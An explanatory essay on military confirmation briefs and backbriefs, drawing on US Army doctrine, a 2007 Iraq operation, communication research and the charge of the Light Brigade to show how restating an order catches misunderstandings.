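# Confirmation Briefs and Backbriefs: Checking That an Order Has Been Understood

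## What the two briefs are and how they are given

A confirmation brief and a backbrief are two short talks that a military subordinate gives to a superior between receiving an order and carrying it out. In the confirmation brief, straight after the order, the subordinate tells the superior what the unit is to do and why. In the backbrief, once there is a plan, the subordinate explains how the unit will do it. The superior listens for anything that differs from what they meant and corrects it before the troops move.

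Commanders need such a check because a headquarters that has studied a problem for days hands its conclusions to people who may be hearing them for the first time, and who are often tired and in a hurry to get back to their units. A commander can learn very little from a nod about what they have taken in, so the commander makes them say what they understood. Pilots similarly give air traffic controllers a readback, a word-for-word repetition of an instruction, to check that they heard it correctly. The military briefs are meant to go further and show whether the listener has understood. Developers of AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task by taking a series of actions with tools, have recently arrived at much the same arrangement, in which the agent restates the task and proposes a plan, and a person corrects or approves the plan before the agent acts. Soldiers disagree about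 how reliable such checks are.

### The vocabulary of orders

An operation order tells subordinate units the situation, the mission and how they are to carry out the operation. American orders have five paragraphs in a fixed sequence: situation, mission, execution, sustainment (supply, transport, medical care), and command and signal (who commands, from where, and by what means of communication). The paragraphs can be long, and annexes follow them. The U.S. Army's staff manual of May 1997, *Staff Organization and Operations* (FM 101-5), contains a sample order for a mechanized division at Frankfurt. Its opening list alone assigns several dozen battalions, companies and smaller detachments to their headquarters. A listener could take accurate notes on such an order and still misunderstand its purpose.

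The commander's intent is the part of an order that briefly states the purpose of the operation and the conditions that count as success. In American practice it usually names a few key tasks as well. Commanders typically write and deliver this part themselves, as Doug Crissman explains in *I Don’t Know What I’ve Said Until You Tell Me What You’ve Heard*, an article for business readers about his time commanding a U.S. Army battalion in Iraq. They address it to people two levels down, so that a platoon leader knows what both the company commander and the battalion commander want.

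Each unit also receives a task, which is what it must do, and a purpose, which is why. The purpose matters because it can still apply when the task no longer makes sense. For example, if a company is ordered to hold a bridge so that a column can cross, but arrives to find the bridge down, it can still help the column by finding a ford. An implied task is one that the order does not state but that the unit must do to carry it out. If the order is to take a hill beyond a river, crossing the river is an implied task, and so is practising with small boats if the company has never used them.

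Confirmation briefs and backbriefs are part of mission command, a style of command in which the superior states the result wanted and leaves the method to the subordinate. The U.S. Army's *FM 6-0 Commander and Staff Organization and Operations* (2014) gives the aim as "disciplined initiative within the commander's intent". Because subordinates choose the method, the commander has to check more than whether they heard the order correctly. The commander uses the confirmation brief to check that they understand the result wanted, and later the backbrief to check that their method is likely to produce it.

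### What goes into each brief

In U.S. Army practice the two briefs differ as follows.

| | Confirmation brief | Backbrief |
|---|---|---|
| Question it answers | What are we to do, and why? | How will we do it? |
| When | Straight after the order | Once the subordinate has a plan |
| Content | The superior's intent; the unit's own task and purpose; how its mission fits with those of its neighbours | The plan from start to finish, with timings, points of coordination and risks |
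| Who listens | The commander and some of the staff, usually with the other subordinates present | The commander, or at battalion level sometimes the operations officer |
| Usual setting | The map or model at which the commander gave the order | A terrain model, or a spot overlooking the ground |

The U.S. Army's *ADP 5-0 The Operations Process* (2019) defines the confirmation brief as one in which subordinate leaders show that they understand the commander's intent, mission and concept of operations (the outline of how the whole operation should unfold), their own unit's tasks and the purpose of each, and how their mission relates to those of other units. Ideally, they brief the commander in person, with selected headquarters staff present. Crissman gives much the same list but also has subordinates describe what success looks like from their own unit's position. This is harder than it sounds,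 because the order may define success only for the operation as a whole, leaving each subordinate to work out what it means for their unit. Crissman allows a few minutes per speaker.

A backbrief needs more preparation than a confirmation brief. The difference, according to the Center for Army Lessons Learned's handbook for junior leaders, *Military Decisionmaking Process* (2015), is that subordinates have had time to complete their plans. One after another, they take the commander through their actions from the start of the mission to its end. Crissman lists the headings as the unit's mission, the commander's intent, the general concept, key timings, points of coordination with adjacent units, risks to the force and risks to the mission. The first two repeat material from the confirmation brief. The repetition is useful because a plan can drift away from its purpose while people work on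 the details, and a commander who hears the purpose and plan together can compare them.

The subordinate analyses the order between the two briefs. The Center for Army Lessons Learned divides this analysis into eighteen steps, and the third is to determine the specified, implied and essential tasks. A leader who gives the confirmation brief minutes after receiving the order will seldom have reached that step, so the Army's 1997 and 2019 lists for that brief do not include implied tasks. A commander who wants to know whether a subordinate has identified them must usually wait for the backbrief, where they should appear as parts of the plan.

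The superior learns about the order as well as about the people receiving it. The U.S. Army's FM 101-5 lists finding problems in the commander's own concept as the first use of the backbrief, ahead of finding problems in the subordinate's concept.

Both briefs normally come before any rehearsal, in which the participants practise the plan together on the ground, on a model or map, or by radio. In large rehearsals that bring different kinds of unit together, participants generally skip whatever the order, confirmation brief or backbrief has already covered, according to the U.S. Army article *Synchronizing Operations in Time, Space, Purpose*. If notice is too short for a detailed rehearsal, the U.S. Army's 2019 text calls for subordinates to backbrief their commander instead.

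### Operation Shurta Nasir

Crissman's article follows one operation through both briefs. Early in 2007 he was a lieutenant colonel commanding a task force of 850 soldiers, newly arrived in Anbar Province in western Iraq. By his account, the CIA had named Anbar the country's most dangerous province a few weeks earlier, and the unit he relieved had worked hard without improving security much. Within ten days his staff had consulted local tribal leaders, joined up with Iraqi security forces and produced a plan to clear the main town in the area and then stay in it, with American soldiers and Iraqi police living and patrolling together in its worst districts. They called the plan Operation Shurta Nasir, which he translates as "Police Victory". Both his own soldiers and the Iraqis were uneasy with the idea.

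His intent statement had three parts. The purpose was to set up a permanent joint presence at several points in the city to protect and reassure the residents, deter insurgents, raise confidence in the Iraqi forces and allow basic services to return. The key tasks he listed were three jointly manned police stations in the most dangerous districts, control of access to the main roads, and the security of the hospital. In the end state, residents would see their own police and army guarding the streets and the edge of the city, with American troops visibly in support, and would have medical care within reach.

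The statement provides a standard to judge by and leaves routes, timings and unit names to other parts of the order. A company commander who found a planned police station in ruins could tell from it that another building in the same district would do but a safer one across town would not, because the purpose was to be seen where the danger was. Crissman claims that soldiers who forgot the rest of the order could have worked from this part alone.

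When he and his staff had finished giving the order, he gathered his six subordinate commanders around a large map of the city and had each of them confirm what he had asked them to do. He began with the leader of the main effort, the unit whose success mattered most to the operation, and then went through the supporting units in order. They checked their notes when exact wording or detail mattered, and otherwise spoke from memory and pointed at the map. This goes further than a readback, because a person who talks through a plan on a map has to show how its parts fit together.

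All six could hear one another, which by his account gave each a better sense of the whole operation and helped them notice where their parts might not fit together. They found several places where one unit would need another's support, and the commanders could start arranging it immediately. He also understood better how each commander saw his own part, and he refined his guidance as a result.

The backbriefs followed in the days and hours before the operation. This time Crissman visited each subordinate at his own location. Most of them had built large terrain models of their portions of the city, and they walked him through their actions step by step, showing where and when each would happen. They also pointed out where they were counting on help from others and where they were worried. He learned more about where the serious risks lay, and went back with further instructions for his staff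 on how to support the six units. A drawback of touring the units, which he does not mention, is that the subordinates do not hear each other's finished plans, as they would if they all briefed in one place. Crissman also gave his own backbrief to General David Petraeus, who took command of coalition forces in Iraq that February.

Crissman describes the operation as an overwhelming success. Many actions did not go as planned, but the leaders on the ground understood the intent and improvised to achieve it. They controlled the city by sunrise, and services and trade returned over the following months. He is certain that the intent statement and the two briefs together helped his units reach a shared understanding of a complex plan.

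The account is good evidence of how a commander conducts these briefs, because he reports at first hand what he heard around the map and at the terrain models, and what he changed as a result. It is weak evidence of what the briefs achieve. The judgement of success is his own, and he now teaches the same techniques to executives at Thayer Leadership, a company that runs leadership courses. He names no specific misunderstanding that either brief revealed. He also does not compare the operation with one prepared differently, and Anbar was changing in 2007 for reasons far larger than one battalion's preparations, above all because many tribal leaders had turned against al-Qaeda.

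### How the American terms changed

The Army did not always have separate names for the two occasions, as Crissman does. *Types of Rehearsals*, from a 1991 Army newsletter, used "backbrief" for both. In the first, subordinates repeated to the commander what he wanted them to do and why, at the place where he had given the order. In the second, after they had developed their plans, they told him how they would do it, ideally from a spot overlooking the ground. The newsletter also recommended a backbrief whenever a commander gave planning guidance, when new commanders or staff officers arrived, and when people were tired.

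The earlier of these two backbriefs demanded more than the confirmation brief that later replaced it. Subordinates had to identify all the specified and implied missions and the critical tasks, then restate their own mission, and they were not to leave until they could. The audience included logisticians as well as the commanders of fighting units. The brief normally came after the leaders had had a chance to consider what they would have to do, which suited its greater demands. A confirmation brief given immediately after the order leaves no time for this, but the commander hears how subordinates understand the order before anyone has spent hours planning on a wrong assumption.

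*Backbriefs*, an appendix to the Army's fire-support manual FM 6-71, describes the same two uses in nearly the same words and applies them to the fire support officer, who plans artillery and other fires for a commander. After receiving the order, this officer names every specified, implied and critical task for fire support. Later, once the target list is settled, he explains how he will carry out the commander's scheme. Each company commander should then require the same of his own fire support officer before issuing the company's order.

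The U.S. Army manual FM 101-5 called the first occasion a confirmation brief and reserved "backbrief" for the second. The confirmation brief was to follow any instructions, including a fragmentary order, which is a short order that changes an existing one. Subordinates were to give backbriefs throughout planning, beginning early enough for the commander to clarify his intent while they were still forming their ideas.

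FM 101-5 also listed both briefs among five types of rehearsal. The other three were the combined arms rehearsal, in which the subordinate units of a force fit their plans together; the support rehearsal, which covers one function such as artillery or supply; and the rehearsal of battle drills and standing procedures. The confirmation brief fits poorly with the manual's definition of a rehearsal as practising an action in preparation for the real performance, because a subordinate who has just received an order has nothing yet to practise. *Rehearsal Types, Techniques, and Considerations*, from the Army's newsletter 98-5, explains the classification more clearly. One earlier manual had listed six types of rehearsal and another three levels, and both had confused the purpose of a rehearsal with the equipment it used, such as a map or a terrain model. The new scheme sorted rehearsals by their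 purpose and their place in the planning timeline, and so included the two briefs as the earliest types.

The same newsletter also uses "briefbacks" for what its own definitions call a confirmation brief. It advises a headquarters to have sketch maps drawn while the commander is still giving the order, so that they are ready for the "briefbacks" immediately afterwards. Evidently the official term had not yet replaced the everyday one.

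By the 2010s the U.S. Army's list of rehearsal types had shrunk to four: the backbrief, the combined arms rehearsal, the support rehearsal and the drill rehearsal. Army Sustainment (2014), the Army's logistics magazine, took these from *ATTP 5-0.1*, an Army guide for commanders and staff officers dated September 2011. The Center for Army Lessons Learned listed the same four in its 2015 handbook. The handbook still has commanders and staffs take part in formal or informal confirmation briefings after issuing an order, but it no longer counts them as rehearsals.

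One likely reason for keeping the backbrief on the list is that it easily turns into practice. In a "rock drill", leaders walk through their actions on a small-scale replica of the ground or move markers across it. The U.S. Army's *FM 6-0* (2014) says this reinforces the backbrief because everyone can see the sequence of tasks. The subordinates who walked Crissman around their terrain models in 2007 were doing something similar.

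The U.S. Army's 2019 text, ADP 5-0, separates the two briefs further. It lists the confirmation brief under its own heading, apart from rehearsals, among the activities that prepare a force for an operation. It mentions the backbrief only in the paragraph on rehearsals, as the thing to do when time is short. New editions of two more detailed manuals, FM 5-0 and FM 6-0, came out in May 2022, as *New and updated field manuals aid commanders, staffs* (Stenson, 2022) announced, and FM 5-0 was published again in November 2024. A serving officer would check those manuals for current wording and the unit's own procedures for the format, which many units prescribe.

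The Marine Corps uses the confirmation brief for purposes that the Army divides between the two briefs. In the Marine Corps University's *8-23 Brief Purpose*, a page of course material, a commanding officer explains that in the confirmation brief the subordinate commander tells him how he understands the intent, as in the Army. But the officer also expects to find gaps in the plan and discrepancies between his plan and those of his subordinates, and to learn how they mean to accomplish the mission. FM 101-5 assigns almost exactly these uses to the backbrief. The Marine Corps also holds its confirmation brief at the end of the planning period, whereas the Army holds its own at the beginning. The Marine Corps University's *8-22 Confirmation Brief* places the brief after the transition brief and transition drills, in which the planners hand a finished plan to the people who will execute it,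 and describes its value as last-minute feedback.

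## The case for briefing back: the errors it catches

Officers who rely on confirmation briefs and backbriefs assume that people often explain things badly. A commander who checks a finished order already knows what it means, and so can easily miss an ambiguity that would puzzle a stranger. More careful drafting removes only the ambiguities that the commander notices. A listener who has missed a point may notice the gap and ask about it, but one who has misunderstood the point sees nothing to ask. The people who most need correcting may therefore stay quiet when the commander asks for questions. Their mistake comes to light only when they describe their intended actions to someone who knows what the order meant. The U.S. Army's *Types of Rehearsals* states the rule: "Do not assume subordinates understand the mission and concept."

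Psychologists have studied both the speaker's side of this failure and the listener's, though mostly with students and everyday sentences.

### What counts as evidence of understanding

The theory behind the argument comes from Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*. People in conversation depend on common ground, the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that they share and know they share. They add to it through a process that Clark and Brennan call grounding. The speaker presents an utterance, and the listener must then accept it by giving some evidence of having understood. The exchange is complete when both believe that the listener has understood well enough for their purpose.

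A listener may not notice that anyone spoke, may notice but not catch the words, may hear the words correctly without understanding what the speaker meant, or may understand. Clark and Brennan illustrate the difference between hearing and understanding with a Marx Brothers joke in which Groucho tells Chico that he wants him to meet Mr. Jones, and Chico asks where. Chico heard every word and could have given a perfect readback.

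Clark and Brennan argue that speakers look for positive evidence that they have been understood, whereas many accounts of language assume that they look only for signs of trouble. Speakers who did only that, they say, would often accept things with little justification. Nods, a "yeah" and steady attention are positive evidence, but they show mainly that the listener thinks they have understood, and the listener may be wrong. A relevant reply is better evidence because the speaker can compare it with what they meant. In ordinary talk, such a reply comes within moments, and a misunderstanding is easy to correct. After an operation order, unless the commander asks for a reply, the first comparable evidence comes from how the subordinate carries out the operation.

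A commander learns more from a restatement in the subordinate's own words than from the order's wording recited back. Exact repetition suits telephone numbers, where only the digits matter, and callers to British directory enquiries repeated the number word for word more than 70 percent of the time. People who want to be sure that they have the same person in mind offer a new description instead. In one recorded conversation a speaker mentions a young gentleman from the park, and the other asks whether he means Joe Wright. Because that description could have turned out wrong, it tested the listener's understanding in a way that repeating the speaker's words would not have.

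Clark and Brennan also hold that people put as little joint effort into a conversation as they can. The two parties may disagree about how much is enough. A father teaching a small boy a game, for example, goes on testing him long after the boy is satisfied that he understands. If officers do the same, a tired commander and a tired subordinate who both feel sure of themselves will settle for a nod, and only a fixed routine will make them check further. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of grounding to AI assistants. The assistants worked out the task a user had in mind from a vague request only 22 to 32 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for people.

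The theory is based on casual talk and telephone calls, in which neither party commands the other. It explains why a restatement is better evidence of understanding than silence, but a commander cannot use it to judge how much better.

### Speakers who think they are clear

Elizabeth Newton, who took her doctorate in psychology at Stanford in 1990, gave people a list of 25 well-known songs and had them tap the rhythm of one on a table while a listener tried to name it. The tappers expected the listeners to succeed about half the time. The listeners named three of the 120 songs, or 2.5 percent, according to The Pastor's Workshop's *Tappers and Listeners*. The usual explanation is that the tapper hears the tune in their head and cannot imagine hearing only the knocks. A commander also hears more in an order than it contains, and so can overestimate how well others will understand it. The size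 of the tappers' error does not carry over to spoken orders, because tapping removes nearly everything that makes a song recognisable.

In a closer test, using ordinary speech, Keysar and Henly (2002), in *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness*, asked people to say ambiguous sentences aloud to convey one particular meaning. According to the Chicago Maroon, the student newspaper at their university, the experiment used 40 pairs, each with a speaker and a listener, and 16 sentences, 12 with ambiguous grammar and four with an ambiguous word. "Angela shot the man with the gun" is grammatically ambiguous because either of them may have had the gun. After each sentence, the speaker turned away, so as not to see the listener's face, and judged whether the listener had understood. The listener chose a meaning and rated their own confidence.

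Listeners misunderstood 39 percent of the sentences. In every hundred sentences, they understood 61, but the speakers thought they had understood 72. Speakers wrongly thought they had failed on 12 percent of the sentences that listeners understood, and wrongly thought they had succeeded on 46 percent of those that listeners misunderstood. The second error affected about 18 sentences in every hundred, or a quarter of those the speakers thought had been understood. (News reports of the study reversed the 46 percent figure, implying that speakers were wrong nearly half the time they thought they were understood, but the other figures rule that out.) Schonwlad reports in *Researchers show people overestimate ability to effectively communicate ambiguous information* that the researchers told the speakers in advance that the sentences were ambiguous, but the speakers still trusted their intonation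 to convey the meaning.

Listeners were just as confident when they had misunderstood as when they had understood. A commander who asks "any questions?" and scans the room for doubtful faces may therefore see none, even among people who have misunderstood the order.

Keysar and Henly then told 37 other people what each speaker had meant and played them the recordings. These overhearers estimated that listeners had understood 56 percent of the time, slightly below the true figure. They knew the intended meaning as well as the speakers did, so this knowledge cannot by itself explain the speakers' optimism. Keysar attributes that optimism to the effort of speaking and to speakers' awareness of every pause and stress they used. A staff officer who helped write an order but did not deliver it may therefore judge its clarity better than the commander who did, which would be another reason to have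 staff at the confirmation brief.

Later experiments had similar results. Language Log's *Illusions of understanding* describes one with Chinese speakers and listeners, in which listeners believed they had picked the right meaning 85 percent of the time but had done so only 44 percent of the time. The speakers estimated that listeners had understood them 70 percent of the time. Epley and Kruger tested written messages as well as speech by asking people to judge whether messages were sarcastic or sincere. The Chicago Maroon reports that participants were right about 75 percent of the time with voice messages but only 50 percent of the time with e-mail, and didn't realise they were doing no better than chance.

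Familiar language can make people too confident that they have understood. In *Can Italians Understand Spanish?* (2026), Italians overestimated their understanding more when they listened to Spanish than when they listened to a Chinese dialect, because the closer language made them more confident. The study didn't test military vocabulary, but the same may happen between two branches of an army that share most of their terms. An infantry officer may check less carefully with a tank officer than with a civilian engineer, whose vocabulary is obviously different.

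These percentages do not measure how often soldiers misunderstand orders. The researchers chose material that was hard to get across, and a real order comes with a map, a situation and much shared training. Keysar replies that people in everyday talk get no warning of ambiguity and so should overestimate themselves more. On either view, a commander's feeling of having been clear and a subordinate's feeling of having understood are poor guides to whether an order has been understood. The experiments are good evidence of the problem, but they do not test the remedy, since no listener had to restate anything. Trials have tested it using readback and teach-back, in which patients explain their treatment to a clinician in their own words.

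### Which brief exposes which error

A restatement can expose an error only if the subordinate has reason to mention the thing that is wrong. Confirmation briefs and backbriefs call for different content, so they expose different errors.

| Error | Confirmation brief | Backbrief |
|---|---|---|
| A misheard detail, such as a time or a grid reference | Yes, if the subordinate says it aloud | Yes, if the plan depends on it |
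| Different meanings for the same term | Only if the subordinate uses other words | Often, because the planned actions show the meaning |
| A missed implied task | Seldom, because the subordinate has not yet analysed the order | Yes, as a gap in the plan |
| The right task with the wrong purpose | Yes | Yes, but after hours of planning |
| A wrong idea of what neighbouring units will do | Yes, especially if the neighbours are listening | Yes, if the plan relies on them |
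| An unworkable subordinate plan | No, because there is no plan yet | Yes |
| A fault in the superior's own order | Sometimes, when two restatements conflict | Often, when the parts will not fit together |

A readback would reliably catch only the error in the first row. The confirmation brief is most valuable for catching misunderstandings about the purpose and the neighbouring units, because the whole plan depends on both.

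Soldiers can easily fail to notice that they understand a term differently. If the order is to "clear" a road, one officer may mean removing the enemy while another means removing mines as well, and hearing the word "clear" repeated will satisfy both. A backbrief usually reveals the difference because the subordinate has to describe the plan, which shows whether it includes people with mine detectors.

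The last row depends on who is mistaken. If the commander has given two companies the same road at the same hour, somebody will notice when both describe their routes. But if the commander wrongly believes that a ford is passable and everyone else accepts this from the order, each restatement will match the order without revealing the mistake.

### An order to one company

Suppose that a battalion commander gives this order, beside a map, to the commanders of three companies:

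> Tonight the battalion opens a route across the river so that a supply column can reach the brigade before daylight. B Company seizes the mill bridge by 0200 and holds it until the column is across, so that the column does not have to stop. A Company occupies the ridge north of the bridge from 0130 to 0300, then moves on to the village. C Company escorts the column, which reaches the bridge at 0230 and needs an hour to cross.

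The commander of B Company writes down the task and the time correctly. He has spent the past week keeping enemy vehicles on the far side of the river, and assumes this task continues that work. He stops listening closely during A Company's part of the order. If the battalion commander asked for questions now, the B Company commander would have none.

In the confirmation brief he says, "We take the mill bridge by 0200 and hold it so that the enemy can't use it." He understands the task but not its purpose. He would have blocked the road with felled trees and wire, which would have stopped the supply column as well as the enemy's vehicles. The battalion commander tells him that the bridge has to stay open, and why.

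He goes on, "A Company will be on the ridge above us until we leave." The commander of A Company, standing at the same map, says his company leaves at 0300. The column will still be crossing then, with nobody keeping the enemy off the ridge. They agree that B Company will send a platoon to take over the ridge. If the two officers had briefed the battalion commander separately, the battalion commander would have had to notice the mismatch himself.

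Three hours later B Company's commander has a plan, and gives his backbrief over a model of the river scratched in the dirt. One platoon will wade across upstream and take the far end of the bridge, a second will take the near end, and the third will go up to the ridge. Then he says, "As soon as we have both ends, I call the column forward." The battalion commander notices that the plan doesn't include searching the bridge. The enemy has held it for a week and may have mined the approaches or fixed explosives underneath, so a search is an implied task of any order to get trucks over it. The confirmation brief could hardly have shown the omission, because "take the bridge by 0200" was a correct account of the task. The company has no one trained to do the search, which the battalion commander should have thought of himself. He lends the company a section of engineers and starts the attack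 half an hour earlier to give them time.

A fourth misunderstanding goes unnoticed in both briefs. The commander of B Company says each time that he will hold the bridge until "the column" is across. He means the trucks that C Company is escorting, but the battalion commander also means the fuel tankers travelling an hour behind them. The difference doesn't affect the plan until the last truck has crossed and B Company packs up to leave. The battalion commander could have caught it by asking, "What will you see when it's time to go?" The subordinate would then have had to describe something specific, such as the tail-lights of the last truck, and the tankers would have come up. Crissman's practice of having subordinates describe success from their own unit's position has a fair chance of producing the same answer without the question.

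### Balaclava, 25 October 1854

The order that sent the British Light Brigade against a Russian battery in the Crimean War is a famous military misunderstanding, and it is well documented because the sender and the recipient quarrelled over it afterwards. The recipient, the Earl of Lucan, who commanded the cavalry, read the orders out in the House of Lords on 19 March 1855. His speech is in Hansard, the official record of debates, under the title *Report of the Battle of Balaklava*. He was defending himself after his recall from the army, which is a reason to treat his version with some care.

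Lord Raglan, the British commander, watched the battle from high ground. Lucan was on the plain below, where ridges and hillocks blocked his view, according to The Victorian Web, a website on Victorian history. That morning the Russians had captured a line of small forts on the heights beside the valley, along with nine British guns.

The trouble began with an earlier order, in which Raglan told the cavalry to advance and take any opportunity to recover the heights. In the original, as Lucan read it, infantry would support the cavalry, "which have been ordered. Advance on two fronts." In the copy that Raglan sent home, the infantry "has been ordered to advance on Two Fronts". The full stop makes the last words an instruction to the cavalry instead of a description of the infantry's orders, an ambiguity similar to those in Keysar and Henly's experiment. Lucan moved his cavalry forward a little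 and waited thirty to forty minutes for the infantry, but Raglan had meant him to advance without waiting. In a letter of 16 December 1854, which Hansard also prints, Raglan explained that the cavalry did not seem to have attended to this order, and that he therefore sent another.

General Airey, of Raglan's staff, wrote out the new order. The cavalry was to move forward quickly, pursue the Russians and try to stop them from removing "the guns". Horse artillery could go with them, French cavalry was on their left, and the order ended with the word "Immediate". Airey named no place and did not say which guns. Raglan meant the captured British guns on the heights, as the National Army Museum explains. He saw the note as a follow-up to the previous order, which had mentioned the heights, and it is fairly clear when read that way. Lucan took it for a new, unrelated order.

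Lucan said he could see neither enemy nor guns from where Captain Nolan, the aide who carried the note, found him. According to the museum and The Victorian Web, he could see one set of guns, the Russian battery at the far end of the valley. In his letter to Raglan of 30 November 1854, which he read to the Lords and Hansard gives in full, Lucan wrote that he objected to the attack as useless and dangerous. Nolan answered that Raglan wanted the cavalry to attack immediately. Lucan asked, "where? and to do what?" Nolan pointed down the valley and replied, "There, my Lord, is your Enemy; there are your Guns." Raglan later observed that the note did not contain the word "attack". Nolan died at the start of the charge and left no account of the conversation.

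Lucan therefore did more than most people do when asked if they have any questions. He asked the right question, but he asked the messenger, Nolan, and got an answer that fitted his mistake. He does not report having stated his own reading of the order, for instance by saying that he was to charge the battery at the end of the valley and asking Nolan to confirm it. Nolan had received spoken instructions before Airey wrote the note, and might have corrected him. He might equally have agreed, since nobody knows how Nolan himself understood the order. Only Raglan and his staff, who were at the top of the hill, could have settled the matter.

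Lucan could have sent a rider back with these questions, but getting an answer would have taken about half an hour. Nolan, an exceptional horseman, had taken up to fifteen minutes to come down and find him, according to History Revealed's *The Charge of the Light Brigade*. Lucan told the Lords that he had no opportunity to send for further instructions, because the order was for immediate action and he believed the French were about to move with him. He added that the Queen's Regulations required officers to obey an order brought by an aide as readily as one from the general in person. Restating the order and waiting for a reply would have meant disregarding the word "Immediate" and, if the Russians really were removing the guns, probably losing them. In hindsight, that would have been better than charging. The charge left 110 killed, 130 wounded and 58 captured, about 40 percent of the brigade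 by the count that Brewminate, a history website, reproduces, and the British did not recover the guns.

The earlier order offered a much better opportunity. Lucan waited more than half an hour for the infantry, with no enemy to fight and riders to spare. If he had sent a rider up the hill to report that he was holding the cavalry back until the infantry arrived, Raglan would have known at once that Lucan had misunderstood him. Raglan's correction could have reached Lucan in about the time he spent waiting.

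## The case against relying on briefs: weakness, time and control

Lord Lucan could easily have sent a rider up the hill to check the order during his half-hour wait for the infantry. Checking is seldom so easy, and some officers doubt that confirmation briefs and backbriefs find enough problems to justify the effort. They argue that talking through a plan exposes fewer faults than practising it, that briefs take up hours subordinates should spend planning, and that a superior who hears a plan will want to rewrite it.

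### Talk and practice

The U.S. Army has long treated the backbrief as a weak form of rehearsal. In 1991 the newsletter *Types of Rehearsals* told commanders that backbriefs reveal problems in execution, but less well than hands-on rehearsals. It also reported that 38 percent of task forces at the Army's combat training centers, where units fight a mock enemy in front of instructors, used backbriefs as their only rehearsal. The newsletter does not compare their results with those of the other task forces, so the figure does not show how much harm the practice did.

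Backbriefs can miss failures of coordination because leaders speak in turn, each describing his own unit's actions from start to finish. For example, the commander of A Company might say that he will reach a crossroads at 0215. Twenty minutes later in the briefing, the commander of D Company says that forty of his vehicles will start crossing it at 0210. Each plan carries out the order, but the two conflict, and somebody has to remember the first time while listening to the second to notice. Four units make six pairs that could conflict like this, and six units make fifteen. It is also hard to tell from a spoken plan how long things take, because "We then move through the gap" is as quick to say for a battalion as for a platoon.

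In a combined arms rehearsal, everyone works to the same clock. In the version the Center for Army Lessons Learned describes, ten minutes might stand for an hour of the operation. Commanders join the discussion when their units would start their tasks and leave when their units would finish, while the intelligence officer moves markers for the enemy. If two columns are due at the same crossroads at the same time, everyone can see them meet there on the model. Participants can also go back to a decision and play out the other choice. A subordinate giving a backbrief may mention that choice but does not have to work through it.

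Barta (2016), in *The Power of the Full Dress Rehearsal*, reported that units at the National Training Center in California mostly rehearsed on terrain models. Leaders typically stepped onto the model, read out their part of the script and left before the next one stepped on. Barta called these sessions back briefs and traced the habit to Iraq and Afghanistan, where units scattered across many outposts had briefed one another over digital networks. Full dress rehearsals, with the soldiers mounted in their own vehicles, were rare. Over ten training rotations, brigades held only seven, and division headquarters had ordered six of those.

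Barta found that after one full dress rehearsal, a brigade processed requests for artillery fire nearly 12 minutes faster on average and broke through obstacles more than an hour faster. These are large gains, but he observed them in a single brigade, and some of the improvement may have come from the practice any unit gets during a rotation.

Pitts (2025), in *Planning*, describes a coordination failure he saw as an observer at Hohenfels, an Army training area in Germany. An airborne infantry battalion was about to attack a town at night, and its plan sent four companies along the same route, some of them to prepare the way for the others. At the end of the final rehearsal, the battalion commander asked for questions, and a company commander asked what order the companies would march in. The battalion's senior officers quickly worked out a sequence and left. The four company commanders stayed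 behind to settle other gaps in the plan, including who would fire into which part of the objective and what each company would do there, but nobody told the battalion's leaders what they had agreed.

Each of those company commanders could have described his own task, purpose and route correctly without anyone noticing that the order of march was missing. The rehearsal had not revealed it either, since the question came up only after everyone had finished. Pitts, a retired colonel who teaches tactics at the Army's staff college, blames the planning, because the battalion had to set the sequence and forgot to.

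He also gives the best reason for holding briefs anyway. The later a gap is found, the harder it is to close. A hard question at a confirmation brief or backbrief is inconvenient but easy enough to deal with. At the rehearsal it is awkward, but the headquarters can still issue a short order to change the plan. During the operation the gap is harder still to fix, and some units learn of it only when an observer points it out afterwards. If the battalion commander at Hohenfels had asked each company commander in a backbrief who would be ahead of him on the road, he would probably have found the omission hours earlier.

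Rehearsals have drawbacks too. *Rehearsal Types, Techniques, and Considerations* ranks the full dress rehearsal highest for the understanding it produces, but warns that it usually takes the most time, needs a large secure area and is likely to attract the enemy's attention. A backbrief needs the fewest resources of any rehearsal type, according to the Center for Army Lessons Learned. Hilliard, Krippel and Moore say in *Strategies for Effective Time Management During the Planning Process* that battalions at the National Training Center often rehearsed in the dark because they had run out of daylight, and that such a poor rehearsal was worse than none.

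The objection is therefore a good one against units that hold only backbriefs. It has less force where a brief comes before a rehearsal, because without the brief a company that has misunderstood its purpose will spend the rehearsal practising the wrong thing. Units preparing for live-fire training commonly do both, according to Barta. The leaders backbrief their concepts, and then the whole unit runs through the attack with blanks or no ammunition. He also suggests that units with time only for a terrain model can easily improve it by keeping all the leaders on it together, each standing in the right place for that moment of the operation.

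### Whose time the briefs use

Army planners follow the one-third rule, under which a headquarters uses no more than a third of the time between receiving a mission and starting it, and leaves the rest to its subordinates. If a battalion receives an order 24 hours before an attack, it has eight hours to produce its own order, which leaves sixteen for its companies. Each company may use five hours and twenty minutes of that. Each platoon may then use about three and a half hours, which leaves the squads about seven. If the battalion takes twelve hours instead of eight, everyone below it has a quarter less time.

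Lieutenant Colonel Fred Dibella applied the rule to field training as well as combat planning, and his tank task force won every simulated battle at the National Training Center. Training magazine's *Case Study* calls this division of time instrumental in the wins, but a unit that strict about time was probably strict about other things too, which may also have contributed.

A backbrief uses part of the two thirds of the planning time left to the subordinate, even though the superior asks for it. If six commanders brief in one place for ten minutes each, every one of them spends fifty minutes listening to the others and then has to travel back. In Iraq, Crissman saved his six commanders most of that time by going to them, which took time out of his own day instead.

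An hour matters a lot at the lower levels. Hilliard, Krippel and Moore report that a company commander at the National Training Center may have only three hours to produce an order. Perez (2025), in *An Approach to Rapid Company and Platoon Planning*, notes that Army courses give students four to eight hours for a short planning exercise, while a lieutenant in the field may have one or two. Staffs often fail to protect this time. Pitts watched newly formed staffs struggle with the planning process and repeatedly deny their subordinates two thirds of the available time.

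Preparation for a brief can take far longer than the brief itself. Liu (2025), a Marine first lieutenant, complains in *The Imperative for Decentralization* that the confirmation brief in many Marine units has become a PowerPoint presentation, often with hundreds of slides, and has in effect replaced the operation order. By his account, officers spend most of their time making slides fit the unit's template, and have less time to rehearse and to brief their own Marines. He does not count the hours, and the briefs he describes are very different from the Army's, which take a few minutes around a map. But both have the same name and the same official aim of giving the commander feedback, which does not require slides.

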